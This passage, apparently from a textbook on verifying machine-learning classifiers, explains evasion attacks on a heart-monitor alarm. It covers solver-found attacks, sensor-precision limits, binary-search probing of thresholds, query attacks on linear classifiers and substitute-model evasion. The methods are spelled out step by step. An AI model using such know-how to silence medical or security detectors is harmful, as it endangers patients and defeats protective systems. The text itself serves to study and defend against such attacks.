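Ordinary testing measures the classifier's accuracy separately, but a claim that patients are safe has to combine that accuracy with the solver's result. Suppose 100 patients need an alarm, the classifier raises it for 80 of them, and the solver proves that malware can't silence 75 of those alarms. The device then protects 75 of the 100 patients, even though the proof covers 94% of the alarms.

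If an independent rule defines who needs an alarm, a solver can also find patients the classifier misses without tampering. The analyst requires the true readings to meet that rule and sets the attacker's limits to zero. If the rule requires an alarm above 130 and someone has set the monitor's threshold to 140, the solver might return an overweight patient with a reading of 135. Often the only standard is a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody can write as a formula, so the analyst needs test cases that a doctor has labeled.

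### From "satisfiable" to a working attack

Falaschi and colleagues also infer from a solution that an attack is possible. This inference can fail too, because the attacker may be unable to produce the values the solver returns.

The two-rule alarm from the earlier section has its smallest attack at x = 11/3 and y = 8/3. If the sensor sends readings with one decimal place, the nearest values are 3.7 and 2.7. With these, 2x + y is 10.1, so rule 1 matches and the alarm goes on. To find an attack the sensor can send, the analyst adds formulas that require 10x and 10y to be whole numbers. The smallest limit that permits an attack then rises from 4/3 to 1.4, at x = 3.7 and y = 2.6.

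For files and web pages the gap is wider, because the attacker has to build a working file or page with the chosen features. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for only about half of their phishing pages. An analyst claiming a practical attack should build the altered file or page, check that it still does its harm, and run it through the deployed detector.

The attacker may also not know the classifier's weights, which the analyst included in the query. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection if the attacker can submit inputs and see whether the alarm goes on. To attack the heart monitor, the attacker could set the age to 40 and try pulses between 100 and 200, halving the remaining range each time. Seven tries locate the threshold of 140 to within one beat per minute, and seven more at age 60 locate the threshold of 130. The line through these two points is approximately the classifier's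 whole rule, P + 0.5A = 160.

Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that an attacker can also use queries to defeat linear classifiers with many features. The attacker starts with one input on each side of the boundary, sees only the labels, and looks for an evading input that requires little total change, where changes to some features may count more than others. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the smallest possible total change as they like. If the features are yes-or-no and all count equally, the attack changes at most twice as many features as necessary.

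An attacker can also collect similar examples and train an approximate copy of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues found that a copy trained on a small substitute data set was enough to evade the real classifier with high probability. The attacker can give the copy to a solver and add a margin for the copy's errors. If the copy's weighted sum for the heart monitor might be wrong by up to 5, the attacker looks for readings that bring it down to 155 instead of 160. For the 40-year-old with a pulse of 150, this means reporting 135 instead of 140, so not knowing the exact weights adds 5 beats to the change the attacker has to make.

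Limiting the number of queries makes the classifier harder to copy, and malware on a sensor may be unable to read the alarm's output. But if the manufacturer sells the same monitor to the public, an attacker can buy one and test it as often as they like.
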